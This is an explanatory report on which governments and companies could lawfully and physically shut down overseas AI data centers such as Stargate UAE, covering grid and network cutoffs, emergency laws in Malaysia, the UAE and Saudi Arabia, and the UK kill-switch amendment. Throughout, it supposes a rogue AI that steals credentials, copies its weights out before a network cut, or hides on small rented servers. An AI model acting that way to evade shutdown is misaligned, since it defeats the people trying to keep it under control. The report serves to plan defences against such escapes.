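# Host-state jurisdiction over overseas AI data centers and the power to shut them down

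## Overseas AI data centers and who controls each part of them

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses the specialized chips used to train and run AI systems. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, but governments and companies are now also building very large sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Malaysia and other countries, often with American chips and American customers. Several governments can have some claim over one of these sites: the country where it stands (the host state) and the countries where the companies that own, run, supply or use it have their headquarters (their home states). If an AI system running there became dangerous, who could stop it, and who would have the legal right to?

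The most serious version of the problem is a rogue AI, meaning a system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and beyond their control. Defenders would want to take away its computing power because an AI model cannot run without it. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which does nothing until chips load it into memory and do arithmetic with it. More chips allow more copies to work in parallel, and further training takes even more chips. A cutoff, which here means stopping a site's computation by removing its power, its network connection or its users' access to the machines, therefore limits what the system can do next. But the weights remain on disk when the power goes, and a copy that has already reached another data center keeps running there. Each place where a copy could run needs somebody with the authority and the means to stop it.

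### Where the computing power is

Researchers usually measure AI computing power, or compute, in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of one H100, a data center chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million units, after growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The best current estimate of where the chips went is in *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs and production records that the research group Epoch AI compiled in October 2026. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. That share of the Stanford total is roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, though the two estimates do not cover exactly the same period.

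Other sources give lower figures for the American share, but they measure different things. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) measures electrical capacity and puts the United States at 67%, or 9.2 of the 13.8 gigawatts (GW) of AI-oriented data centers worldwide in 2024. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) quotes a figure of 54% for computing capacity in general, from the market research firm Synergy Research Group. Epoch AI's number fits the question best because it counts chips, which are what a rogue AI would need. Its weakness is that smugglers do not declare their shipments accurately. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server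 imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Some machines recorded as being in Malaysia may therefore be in China, where no Malaysian order would reach them.

Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi is an unusually well-documented overseas project. OpenAI's launch statement, *Introducing Stargate UAE* (May 2025), names five partners: the Emirati AI company G42, the cloud provider Oracle, Nvidia, the network equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. They planned a 1 GW cluster, with the first 200 megawatts (MW) to go live in 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the cluster is the first phase of a 5 GW campus under a framework between the U.S. and UAE governments, and G42 leads the consortium.

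Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a directory entry updated on November 23, 2026, lists the site as under construction, with 0 MW of current capacity, G42 as the likely chip owner and OpenAI as the user. For the first quarter of 2028, Epoch AI projects 1,000 MW of IT power (power for the computing equipment, excluding cooling) and about 2.02 million H100-equivalents, at a capital cost of $37.9 billion. That computing capacity would be about an eighth of the Stanford count of the world's AI compute, although the world total will have grown a great deal by 2028.

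It is safest to treat the first 200 MW as close to opening but not yet running, since no news outlet seems to have reported a start by December 5. Epoch AI's timeline lists two buildings, with a combined 253,000 H100-equivalents, as operational on December 1, 2026, but that date is a projection. The latest satellite image behind it is from November 16, 2025, when both buildings were only partly complete. Epoch AI estimated the remaining construction time by comparison with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which was itself running more than a year late. Reuters also reported in September that the 200 MW would come online this year (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

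This opening phase alone, with 253,000 H100-equivalents, could run more than 31,000 copies of a model at once if each copy filled a server with eight H100s. That is an illustrative assumption, since models vary a lot in size. The UAE had 476 MW of data center capacity in operation in November 2026, the most in the Gulf, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026). A finished Stargate UAE would roughly triple that capacity.

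The remaining 4 GW may not be built on a single campus. Officials began to revise the design after Iranian attacks damaged data centers in the UAE in March 2026. People familiar with the plan told Reuters that the later phases will likely be spread across several locations around the country, some perhaps underground. G42 responded that work is progressing as planned. If the sources are right, anyone shutting down the whole project would have to cut off many buildings, each with its own power feed and fiber routes.

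The public figures for the other hosts cover plans and permits more than working machines. In Saudi Arabia, Humain, which is backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, intends to build more than 6 GW of computing capacity and hopes to raise a first $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Washington approved the export of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar on November 23, 2026. Up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centers in Qatar and the rest to QAI, Qatar's state-owned AI company, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). Malaysia has approved 117 data centers worth 385.7 billion ringgit, according to The Star's *Govt to ensure power demands of data centres do not affect other industries* (2026), but these figures do not separate AI sites from ordinary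 ones.

### The layers of control

To run a model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI needs a building, electricity, a fiber connection, someone to keep the servers working, the right to use another company's chips, its own software and accounts, and a designer that supplies and supports the chips. Different parties provide these things, and most of them could withdraw what they provide. In the table, the operator is the company that runs the data center or provides its cloud service day to day, the chip owner is the company that owns the chips, and the tenant is the company that uses the computing power.

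The operator of Stargate UAE is the hardest entry to fill in. In a joint press release in May 2025, the partners announced that G42 would build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. "Operate" could mean managing the cloud software that assigns work to servers, or running the physical plant, including switchgear, cooling and guards. The partners do not appear to have published which companies do which job. The grid and network entries are also inferences, based on which companies normally supply these services in Abu Dhabi.

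| Layer | What the party can switch off | State it answers to | At Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Entry to the site and, with people on the spot, everything inside it | Host state, plus the owner's home state if the owner is foreign | G42, which answers to the UAE |
| Grid supply | Outside electricity; batteries and generators may keep the site going for a time | Host state | Probably Abu Dhabi's state-controlled utilities, which answer to the UAE |
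| Network links | Traffic in and out; the chips inside can go on computing | Host state for cables and exchanges on its soil, other states for the far ends of international cables | Probably the telecom companies e& and du, which answer to the UAE |
| Operator | Single servers, customer accounts or the whole site, from a control room or remotely | Its home state, and the host state for staff and equipment on site | OpenAI and Oracle (US) under the 2025 announcement, perhaps with G42 (UAE) for the physical plant |
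| Chip owner | Its own machines, by instructing the operator or ending the tenant's right to use them | Its home state, and the host state because the chips are there | Likely G42 (UAE), possibly Oracle (US) for some |
| Tenant | Its own programs, accounts and running models | Its home state, and the host state for what it does on site | OpenAI (US) |
| Chip designer | Future deliveries, software updates and technical support; installed chips only if they have a function for remote disablement | Its home state | Nvidia (US) |

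Remote disablement, in the bottom row, means stopping chips or servers from working by sending a command or withholding an authorization they need. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches. If that is still true, Nvidia can gradually weaken a site by cutting off supplies, but it cannot shut the site down immediately.

The Emirati entries cluster at the top of the table and the American ones at the bottom, and the layers work differently. Opening a circuit breaker stops every program on the circuit once any backup power is gone, no matter who holds the passwords. A tenant or cloud operator works through software, which is faster and far more precise in an ordinary emergency. OpenAI could end one misbehaving job from San Francisco without affecting the jobs running alongside it. With a rogue AI, the software route is the one most likely to fail, because a system beyond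 its developer's control may also have obtained the developer's credentials or tampered with the management tools. Shutting it down would then depend on people with physical access to the equipment, most of which seems to be under Emirati control at Stargate UAE.

At full size, the planned campus could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). A site cannot get that much electricity without the state's close involvement, so the state can closely monitor the site's consumption and has some control over its supply.

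G42 is also an unusual chip owner. The Straits Times noted that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls the company, is the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president. A foreign government that wants a shutdown might get one with a few calls, because the man who controls the likely chip owner is also a senior figure in the host state. But if the Emirati government refused, there would be little point in asking G42 to act on its own as a fallback.

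Epoch AI lists G42 as the likely owner, but notes that "G42 and/or Oracle" may buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year under reported export agreements. If Oracle owned the chips, the US government could give orders directly to their owner. Qatar will have both arrangements. The owners of its American-owned data centers will answer to the US government, while QAI answers to the Qatari government as both its host and home state.

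### Who may make rules and who may carry them out

Whether a government may lawfully shut down a data center depends on its jurisdiction, which international lawyers divide into types. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules for people or conduct, sometimes including people and conduct abroad. Enforcement jurisdiction is its authority to carry out those rules through physical or official acts, such as sending inspectors, seizing servers or arresting an engineer who refuses to shut them down. A state's officials normally may not enforce its rules in another country, even when those rules apply to conduct there.

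The usual source for this is the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. The French steamer *Lotus* had collided with a Turkish coal ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch and tried him. France protested that Turkey had no right to try a foreigner for something he did on a French ship outside Turkish territory. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The court held that international law contained no rule against the prosecution and that the collision had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish territory.

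The judges were much stricter about enforcement. They wrote that a state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State" unless a custom or a treaty permits it. Turkey had complied with this rule, because it applied its law to an act outside its borders but arrested the officer only once he was in a Turkish port.

Lawyers have argued for a century over the idea in *Lotus* that a state may legislate about events abroad unless some rule forbids it, and states later reversed the result for ship collisions by treaty. The case's limit on enforcement has lasted better. The Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, an influential American summary of the field, also provides that a state may not enforce its law on another state's territory without that state's consent.

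The most common basis for a state's right to make rules for a data center is the territorial principle, which covers conduct inside a state's territory and, as Richardson and colleagues explain, conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. The host state has the clearest claim because the building, staff and machines are on its soil. Other states can have a claim based on effects. If an AI system running in Abu Dhabi crippled hospitals in Germany, Germany could claim the right to apply its criminal law to whoever was responsible, much as Turkey did, but it would be just as unable to send police to the site.

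Home states rely on the nationality principle, under which a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Richardson and colleagues call a company a "jurisdictional hook" because a government can use it to claim authority over activity abroad that it could not otherwise regulate. The United States can use this hook widely, since American companies operate 48% of the data center projects outside the country in their sample, measured by investment value. The hook is weaker where a parent company works through a local subsidiary, because international law traditionally gives a company the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. The home state can then give orders to the parent, which has to pass them on to the subsidiary.

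These grounds overlap, and they do not rank one valid claim above another for every purpose. A valid claim also does not by itself give a government control. Richardson and colleagues argue that whether a government gets its way depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation, and its agreements with other states. The wider AI supply chain has the same gap between where companies are headquartered and where activity takes place. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in that chain, but activity on Swiss soil to only one. In Vietnam, local firms account for one position and Vietnamese territory for four. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither kind of connection establishes government control by itself.

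Stargate UAE illustrates the basic problem that these rules create for a cutoff abroad. Suppose the US government wants the cluster shut down and has a statute that authorizes the order. It can order OpenAI and Oracle to stop their work there because both are American. It can enforce the order without acting in Abu Dhabi, because the companies have executives, offices and bank accounts in the United States, where it can fine or prosecute them. The companies then take the steps within their control, such as ending jobs, revoking accounts and telling their staff on site to power down the servers.

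Those staff, however, are in the UAE and subject to Emirati law. The Emirati government could forbid them to touch the equipment and enforce the ban on the spot, which Washington cannot do with its own order. If G42 owns the chips and employs the person beside the breaker, Washington cannot claim authority over either on the basis of American nationality. It may have many other ways to press G42, which needs more chips, but that pressure works only if G42 or the Emirati government gives in. If the companies fail, refuse or turn out not to control the right switch, the United States cannot lawfully send marshals or engineers to shut down the site, or take any other action there, without Emirati consent.

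A host state such as the UAE can use its authority over its own territory to send police and technicians into a data center, order the utility to cut its power and detain anyone who interferes. But if OpenAI is running the same model in Texas, Emirati officials cannot switch it off there, and an Emirati order to OpenAI's managers in San Francisco would have force only to the extent that OpenAI has interests in the UAE.

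## How a host government can cut power and network connections

To shut down a data center on its own soil, a host government needs a senior official to make the decision, a ministry or regulator to pass the order to a utility or telecom company, and an employee there to open a circuit breaker or disable a fiber link. Someone then has to check that the machines have stopped. In the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, the state controls or has large stakes in many of the companies involved. None of the three countries appears to have a law for shutting down a data center because of what an AI system is doing there, but all three have emergency powers that a determined government could probably stretch to cover it.

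### From the order to a dark building

A site that draws 200 MW needs its own substation, usually fed by high-voltage lines along at least two routes. The grid company's control room can normally open the breakers on those lines remotely, and each breaker opens in a fraction of a second. Most of the delay comes earlier, while a duty engineer checks that the order is genuine and that the grid can cope with the sudden loss of demand. In July 2024, a line fault in northern Virginia led about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. The grid lost roughly 1,500 MW of demand, and its operators had to bring the voltage down. For the same reason, engineers would want to use stages to disconnect a campus as large as the full Stargate UAE.

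Servers keep running at first when the grid breakers are opened. Batteries power them for a few minutes while generators start, and a well-designed site may make the switch without interrupting any computing jobs. Police and technicians then have to enter the building, stop the generators and open the switches between the batteries and the servers. They will need either the site's electrical staff or good electrical drawings, since a large campus has hundreds of switchboards.

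To cut the network, the government orders every company with fiber into the site to disconnect it. Each company can disable its equipment at the far end of the link or send someone to unplug the cable. The chips can keep computing, but the system loses its users and its easiest route for copying itself elsewhere. If a rogue AI might try to do that, this is a reason to cut the network before the power. A model with one terabyte of weights could be copied over a 100-gigabit-per-second link in about 80 seconds, so even a short delay between cutting the power and cutting the network could matter. The telecom companies also have to know about every link, including private fiber that the tenant leases directly and any satellite terminal on the roof.

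Confirming that a data center has shut down takes several kinds of evidence. The utility's meter shows only that grid power has stopped. OpenAI would see its servers in Abu Dhabi disappear from its monitoring screens, but the same would happen if they had lost only their network connection. Inspectors would therefore have to measure the current on the output side of the batteries, confirm that the generators are off and walk through the halls. Guards would then need to stay, because anyone who can close the breakers can restart the site.

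### Malaysia

Malaysia's Electricity Supply Act 1990 requires a license to generate or supply electricity. On the Malay Peninsula, which includes the data center hub of Johor, the Energy Commission regulates the industry and Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB) runs the grid. TNB is a listed company, but the sovereign wealth fund Khazanah Nasional and other state-linked funds are its main shareholders, and the finance ministry holds a special share. Sabah and Sarawak, the Malaysian states on Borneo, have their own electricity regulators.

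The act lets TNB disconnect customers who steal electricity or tamper with a meter, after giving them notice. TNB can also disconnect customers who don't pay. A data center that pays its bills and keeps its wiring safe gives TNB none of these grounds, whatever its chips are computing. The notice could also warn a rogue system that had access to the operator's email.

The Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 fits an AI emergency much better. Section 266 applies in a public emergency or "in the interest of public safety". The king, or a minister he authorizes, can then suspend a license, take temporary control of a licensee's network or services, and bar anyone from using them. A certificate signed by the king or the minister is conclusive proof that there is an emergency. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), which regulates the sector, would pass the order to the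 companies with fiber into the site. These would often include Telekom Malaysia, in which Khazanah is also a major shareholder.

Section 266 may also apply to services run inside the data center. It covers applications services, and MCMC has required cloud providers to hold a license for these since 2022. A minister could therefore try to suspend a cloud operator's service in Johor as well as its outside network connections. A company that fills a rented hall with servers for its own use might not hold this license, and the minister would then have to act through its telecom suppliers.

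To cut off the electricity, the government would probably have to use its general security powers. The National Security Council Act 2016 allows it to declare a security area, where officials can take temporary possession of buildings. Under Article 150 of the constitution, the king can proclaim an emergency and issue ordinances with the force of law. He proclaimed one for the whole country in January 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the ordinance that followed allowed the authorities to take over private land and buildings. The Cyber Security Act 2024 is narrower. It lets the head of the national cybersecurity agency direct operators of critical information infrastructure to take measures in response to an incident, but a commercial AI site might not be classed as such infrastructure.

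In Malaysia, a clear statute would support an order to cut network connections. An order to cut power would need a proclamation, a declaration or TNB's willingness to act on a minister's instruction before the legal basis was settled. Given its shareholders, TNB would probably be willing.

### The UAE and Saudi Arabia

In Abu Dhabi, the federal government would order a network cut and the emirate would order a power cut. Telecommunications are a federal matter under the UAE constitution, while each emirate can run its own electricity system. Abu Dhabi's transmission and distribution companies belong to TAQA, a listed utility group that the emirate's government controls through a holding company. The emirate's Department of Energy regulates electricity under Law No. 2 of 1998 and Law No. 11 of 2018, which cover licenses, security of supply, prices and safety. Neither law appears to provide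 for disconnecting a customer because of the software it runs.

The federal Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA) licenses the network companies e& and du under Federal Decree-Law No. 3 of 2003 and can give them binding instructions. A federal sovereign fund, the Emirates Investment Authority, owns 60% of e& and about half of du. Both companies already block websites and internet calling services on TDRA's instructions, so they have staff and procedures for carrying out government orders. However, neither company seems to have published a procedure for disconnecting a whole campus, which is a different job from blocking a web address.

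The UAE also has a general emergency body, the National Emergency Crisis and Disasters Management Authority. Its founding law, Federal Decree-Law No. 2 of 2011, defines emergencies broadly and makes it responsible for coordinating federal and local agencies, so it is well suited to coordinate orders to cut power and network connections. The division between federal and emirate powers matters less at the highest level, because Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan is both president of the UAE and ruler of Abu Dhabi.

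If the later phases of Stargate UAE end up in several emirates, a national cutoff would involve control rooms under different owners. Dubai has its own utility, DEWA, and the federal company Etihad Water and Electricity supplies the northern emirates, including Ajman.

Saudi Arabia has a more centralized system. The Saudi Electricity Regulatory Authority and the Ministry of Energy oversee the power industry under the Electricity Law of 2020. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns about three quarters of the Saudi Electricity Company, which owns the national transmission company. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) regulates networks under the Telecommunications and Information Technology Act of 2022 and supervises cloud and data center providers. PIF owns roughly 62% of stc, the largest telecom company.

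The Saudi regulator CST can suspend a provider's services as a penalty for breaking the rules, but a data center could follow every rule and still host a rogue AI. The kingdom's broadest provision is in the Basic Law of Governance, which serves as its constitution. Article 62 allows the king to take urgent measures against a danger that threatens the kingdom's safety or its people's security and interests. An AI emergency could easily meet that description, and the article does not limit the measures to particular industries.

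PIF also backs Humain, so it has stakes in the likely chip owner, the grid company and the largest network company. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both PIF and Humain and is also prime minister. He could order a shutdown through government or company channels, and those below him would have little reason to wait for a legal opinion. If he refused to allow a shutdown, none of these routes would be available.

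| | Malaysia (Peninsula) | Saudi Arabia | Abu Dhabi, UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity regulator | Energy Commission | Saudi Electricity Regulatory Authority | Abu Dhabi Department of Energy |
| Company that opens the grid breaker | TNB; state-linked funds are the main shareholders | Saudi Electricity Company's transmission subsidiary; PIF owns about three quarters of the parent | TAQA's network companies; Abu Dhabi government has control |
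| Telecom regulator | MCMC | CST | TDRA |
| Main network companies | Telekom Malaysia and private rivals | stc, Mobily and Zain | e& and du |
| Broadest emergency basis | Section 266 for networks; Article 150 for everything else | Article 62 of the Basic Law | Federal emergency law and rulers' decrees |
| Explicit power over AI data centers | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |

Vague powers let a government respond to a danger its lawmakers did not foresee, but they also leave officials a lot to improvise. None of these laws seems to require a data center to install a remote cutoff for the government or practice a shutdown. A site might also have some legal protection. For example, if the host had granted another country immunity for a data embassy, host officials might need that country's permission to enter.

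### Laws that name the shutdown

The clearest model for an explicit shutdown power is a clause proposed in the United Kingdom. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed it in June 2026 for the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and it would let a minister order a data center to shut down. Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) lists 11 other MPs as supporters, mostly from Labour but including two Conservatives. Members of the House of Lords later proposed a revised version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

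The Lords clause would not have created the power immediately. It would have allowed the government to make regulations that gave a minister the power to shut down data centers, or AI systems in large-scale use. To give an order, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- an important network or information system has suffered a security or operational compromise;
- an AI system, acting autonomously or not, has caused or contributed to it;
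- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The most useful part of the clause would require data center operators to prepare for a shutdown order. They would have to install the equipment needed to carry it out, give the minister a secure channel for sending it, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could not restart until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. An operator that ignored these duties would commit a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

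If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was breaking these rules or was about to, officials could close the premises and turn off the systems themselves. The clause does not require a judge's approval first, but the operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown order.

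The first condition is a weak point because a rogue AI could be quietly training a successor or buying computing power abroad without yet having compromised any British network. Defenders would want to act at that stage, but the operator's lawyers could argue that the minister had no grounds. A host that borrowed the text might do better to make a credible loss of control sufficient grounds on its own.

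Sobel's clause never came to a vote in the Commons. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments put to a vote on June 16, and his is not among them. The bill then went to the Lords, where a committee considered it on September 1 and 3 (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the peers' campaign for what they called a "vital safety net".

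The government rejected the idea within days. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) relays a BBC report in which the Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off", arguing that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly warned the BBC that superintelligent systems built in the United States would still overwhelm Britain.

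This objection applies strongly to a country that mainly uses AI running abroad. It applies less to a host with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, because a shutdown there would remove computing power the system was using, even if copies survived elsewhere.

Ministers chose other measures instead of the shutdown clause. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on October 12, Narayan (2026) promised a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. A week later the government proposed an amendment that would help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on November 24. The bill was still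 going through Parliament at the end of that month. The shutdown clause has very probably failed, given the government's opposition and its alternative measures.

The bill contains a separate power to direct regulated companies on national security grounds. In February the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick wanted to add an explicit power to order them to "remove, disable or modify hardware, software or other facilities", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). Without those words, a minister might still try to use the general power to stop a data center, but the operator could contest the order more easily.

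Two members of the US Congress introduced a bill in July 2026 that would give the federal government an emergency power over rogue models (Scroxton, 2026, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*). In October 2026, the parliament of Singapore, across the strait from Johor, passed a law that will require licenses for about two thirds of the country's 70 data centers. The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their Singapore turnover (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). The law is mainly meant to improve security, resilience and energy efficiency, not to shut down AI. But licensing does give a government a named company that must respond to it, and the government could add shutdown duties to the license later.

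Texas already has a law for disconnecting data centers during grid emergencies. Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025. It covers large loads, normally customers with a demand of at least 75 MW, that connect to the grid after 2025. When the grid operator ERCOT orders emergency power cuts, these customers must be ready to reduce their demand or have the utility disconnect them. The law is meant to keep homes and hospitals supplied. GCN's *States consider emergency cutoffs as AI strains power grid* (2025) describes Texas as the first state to act and reports that grid operators elsewhere are discussing similar rules.

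The Texas law makes the utility and the customer settle how a disconnection will work before the site opens, which the Gulf states and Malaysia do not seem to have done. But the law applies only during an electricity shortage, so it would not cover a rogue AI when power is plentiful. ERCOT can also tell some large customers to switch to their backup generators, and a data center that did so would comply fully with the law while keeping all its chips running.

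### What happened in real cutoffs

No government is publicly known to have shut down a large data center because of a rogue AI. The closest evidence comes from governments that cut off whole populations or cryptocurrency miners. Like AI computing, mining takes many specialized machines and a lot of electricity, and the owner loses money whenever the machines stop.

Kazakhstan cut both power and network connections in January 2022. Protests over fuel prices began on January 2 and spread to Almaty, the largest city. The authorities disrupted mobile internet on January 4 and cut off almost the entire country on the afternoon of January 5. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity at about 2% of normal levels. Kazakh law lets the security services order telecom companies to suspend service, and because the state-controlled company Kazakhtelecom dominates the market, only a few companies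 had to carry out the order. The blackout lasted about five days, with short periods when service returned.

Kazakhstan had about 18% of the world's Bitcoin mining capacity in August 2021, according to University of Cambridge estimates. Within hours of the shutdown, the Bitcoin network's estimated computing power dropped by about 12%. Estimates of computing power are noisy because analysts infer them from how quickly miners produce new blocks, but a drop of that size suggests that the order quickly took a large part of the country's mining offline.

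It also shows how indiscriminate a national shutdown is. Banks, cash machines and phone services failed along with the mines, and people could not get reliable news during a violent crisis. Miners earn nothing without a connection, so they have good reason to stop, but a rogue AI could keep working on whatever was already in the building and might wait for service to return briefly. To isolate one data center, a government would do much better to cut the site's own links.

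With electricity already short, the grid operator KEGOC gave notice that it would stop supplying the miners from January 24 to the end of the month. It could cut off registered miners within days because it knew where they were and how much power they used. Unregistered miners were harder to stop, and the energy ministry had estimated in 2021 that they might be drawing up to 1,200 MW, about twice as much as the registered ones.

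Inspectors spent weeks finding the mines. In February the ministry announced that it had disconnected 13 sites with a combined 202 MW. By mid-March the financial monitoring agency had counted 106 closed operations. Owners had shut down 55 voluntarily, and the authorities had forced the other 51 to close. Investigators linked several of the mines to powerful businesspeople, including a brother of former president Nursultan Nazarbayev. These businesspeople had drawn industrial amounts of power without registering, and they were protected until the political leadership turned against them.

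Malaysia's miners operate on a smaller scale and hide better. The energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that inspectors had found 13,827 premises using stolen electricity to mine cryptocurrency between 2020 and August 2025, and that the thefts had cost TNB, the national utility, about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion). The miners typically bypass the meter in a rented shop or house, so TNB has to notice when a local substation sends out more power than its customers pay for. Teams then search the area, sometimes with heat-detecting drones. Disconnecting the right building is easy once they find it, but the miners often rent another one and start again.

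Police sometimes destroy the equipment to prevent this. In Miri, Sarawak, they seized 1,069 mining machines in raids between February and April 2021 and later crushed them with a steamroller. A government dealing with a rogue AI might likewise have to remove the chips or the storage drives, because cutting the power leaves both intact.

No one could hide an AI campus of several hundred megawatts this way, because it needs a substation and months of construction, and satellites can see it. The Kazakh and Malaysian cases are more relevant to what an AI might do after a large site is shut down. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, roughly as much as three Bitcoin mining machines. If a model can run on one such server, a copy could run in a Malaysian shop, and inspectors would have to look for it in the same slow way. They might have even fewer clues, because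 TNB's search for missing power would not find a shop that paid its electricity bill.

### On-site power

The more electricity a site can generate for itself, the less a host government can do from the grid's control room. Most data centers have generators with enough fuel for a day or two, and some newer ones have their own gas plants, which can run for as long as fuel arrives. Malaysia is now pushing developers to supply their own power. The research firm BMI expects new data centers in Johor to need 18% of the peninsula's electricity supply by 2031, up from 6% in 2026. Xinhua's *Malaysia data center boom to strain electricity supply* (2026) cites the firm as saying that operators must now show they have their own power and water before they connect to the grid. The Star's *Data centres face power test* (2026) reported that the award letters for fewer than 30 new projects are said to require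 an "off-grid" energy supply. Some developers may meet this requirement through a contract with a solar farm elsewhere, in which case TNB could still cut the power. But a site with its own gas plant could keep running after TNB disconnected it, and one with its own water would not overheat if the local water company cut off its supply. The government would still have legal control, because the Electricity Supply Act also requires licenses for private power plants, and it could stop gas deliveries wherever the state oil company, Petronas, supplies the fuel. On-site solar panels and batteries need no deliveries, so the police would have to go in and switch them off. Malaysia could keep the ability to shut sites down quickly by requiring each new one to install a master switch that also disconnects its private supply, and by testing that switch before the site opens.

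## How a home government reaches a foreign data center through its companies

A government can sometimes stop work in a foreign data center by ordering a company under its own jurisdiction to do so, relying on the nationality principle. Staff at the company's headquarters carry out the order with the remote tools they already use to run the site. The host government does not have to agree, and it may not find out until the machines stop.

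Suppose the US government orders an American cloud company to shut down a customer's model in Johor. The company's lawyers work out what the order covers, and its engineers in the United States log in to the site's management systems. The engineers can revoke the customer's accounts, which locks users out within minutes but may leave the model running. They can also stop the customer's jobs through the scheduler, the software that assigns work to servers. If a server does not respond, they can usually turn it off through its baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the circuit board that works even when the main system has crashed.

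If the company encrypts the weights on disk and keeps the key in the United States, it can also withhold the key. Anyone who restarted the servers in Johor could not then load the model. Withholding the key does not affect a copy that is already running, because its weights are decrypted in memory, so the engineers still have to stop the jobs.

All these tools need a network connection. If Malaysia disconnected the site's fiber first, perhaps to stop a rogue AI from copying itself elsewhere, the engineers would lose their controls, so Malaysia and the company would have to agree on who acts first. They could keep a separate management link open, but a rogue AI might escape through it.

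### How much computing power American companies operate

How far a home government can reach through its companies depends on who runs the world's data centers. Richardson and colleagues searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 outside the United States, in 123 countries and worth $360 billion. To identify the operators, they started with a list of well-known providers, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Huawei and Orange, then checked by hand that each one actually operated the project. They did not count companies that supplied only money or hardware.

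| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies have a much larger share of investment than of projects because they tend to run the expensive ones. Their share was even higher among projects that sources described as having AI uses.

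Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of projects, which held 36% of the investment. Some of those operators are probably American, so the 48% US share may be too low. US companies accounted for about 75% of the value of projects with a known operator. But China publishes little about its data centers, and better Chinese data would push the US share down. The sample also includes planned sites, some of which may never open, and it uses investment as a stand-in for computing power because few projects publish their chip counts.

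The definition of an operator also matters for a cutoff. An American company that rents a hall in a local firm's building and sells cloud services from it counts as the operator. It can stop its customers' computing jobs, but the staff who can physically cut the power may work for another company.

Richardson and colleagues added their result to the Synergy Research Group's 54% figure for capacity on US soil and concluded that the US government might have a legal claim over about 76% of total capacity, or up to 80% for AI data centers. These figures are best read as a rough upper limit on the share of capacity whose operators Washington could send an order to. They do not measure how much computing power such orders would shut down.

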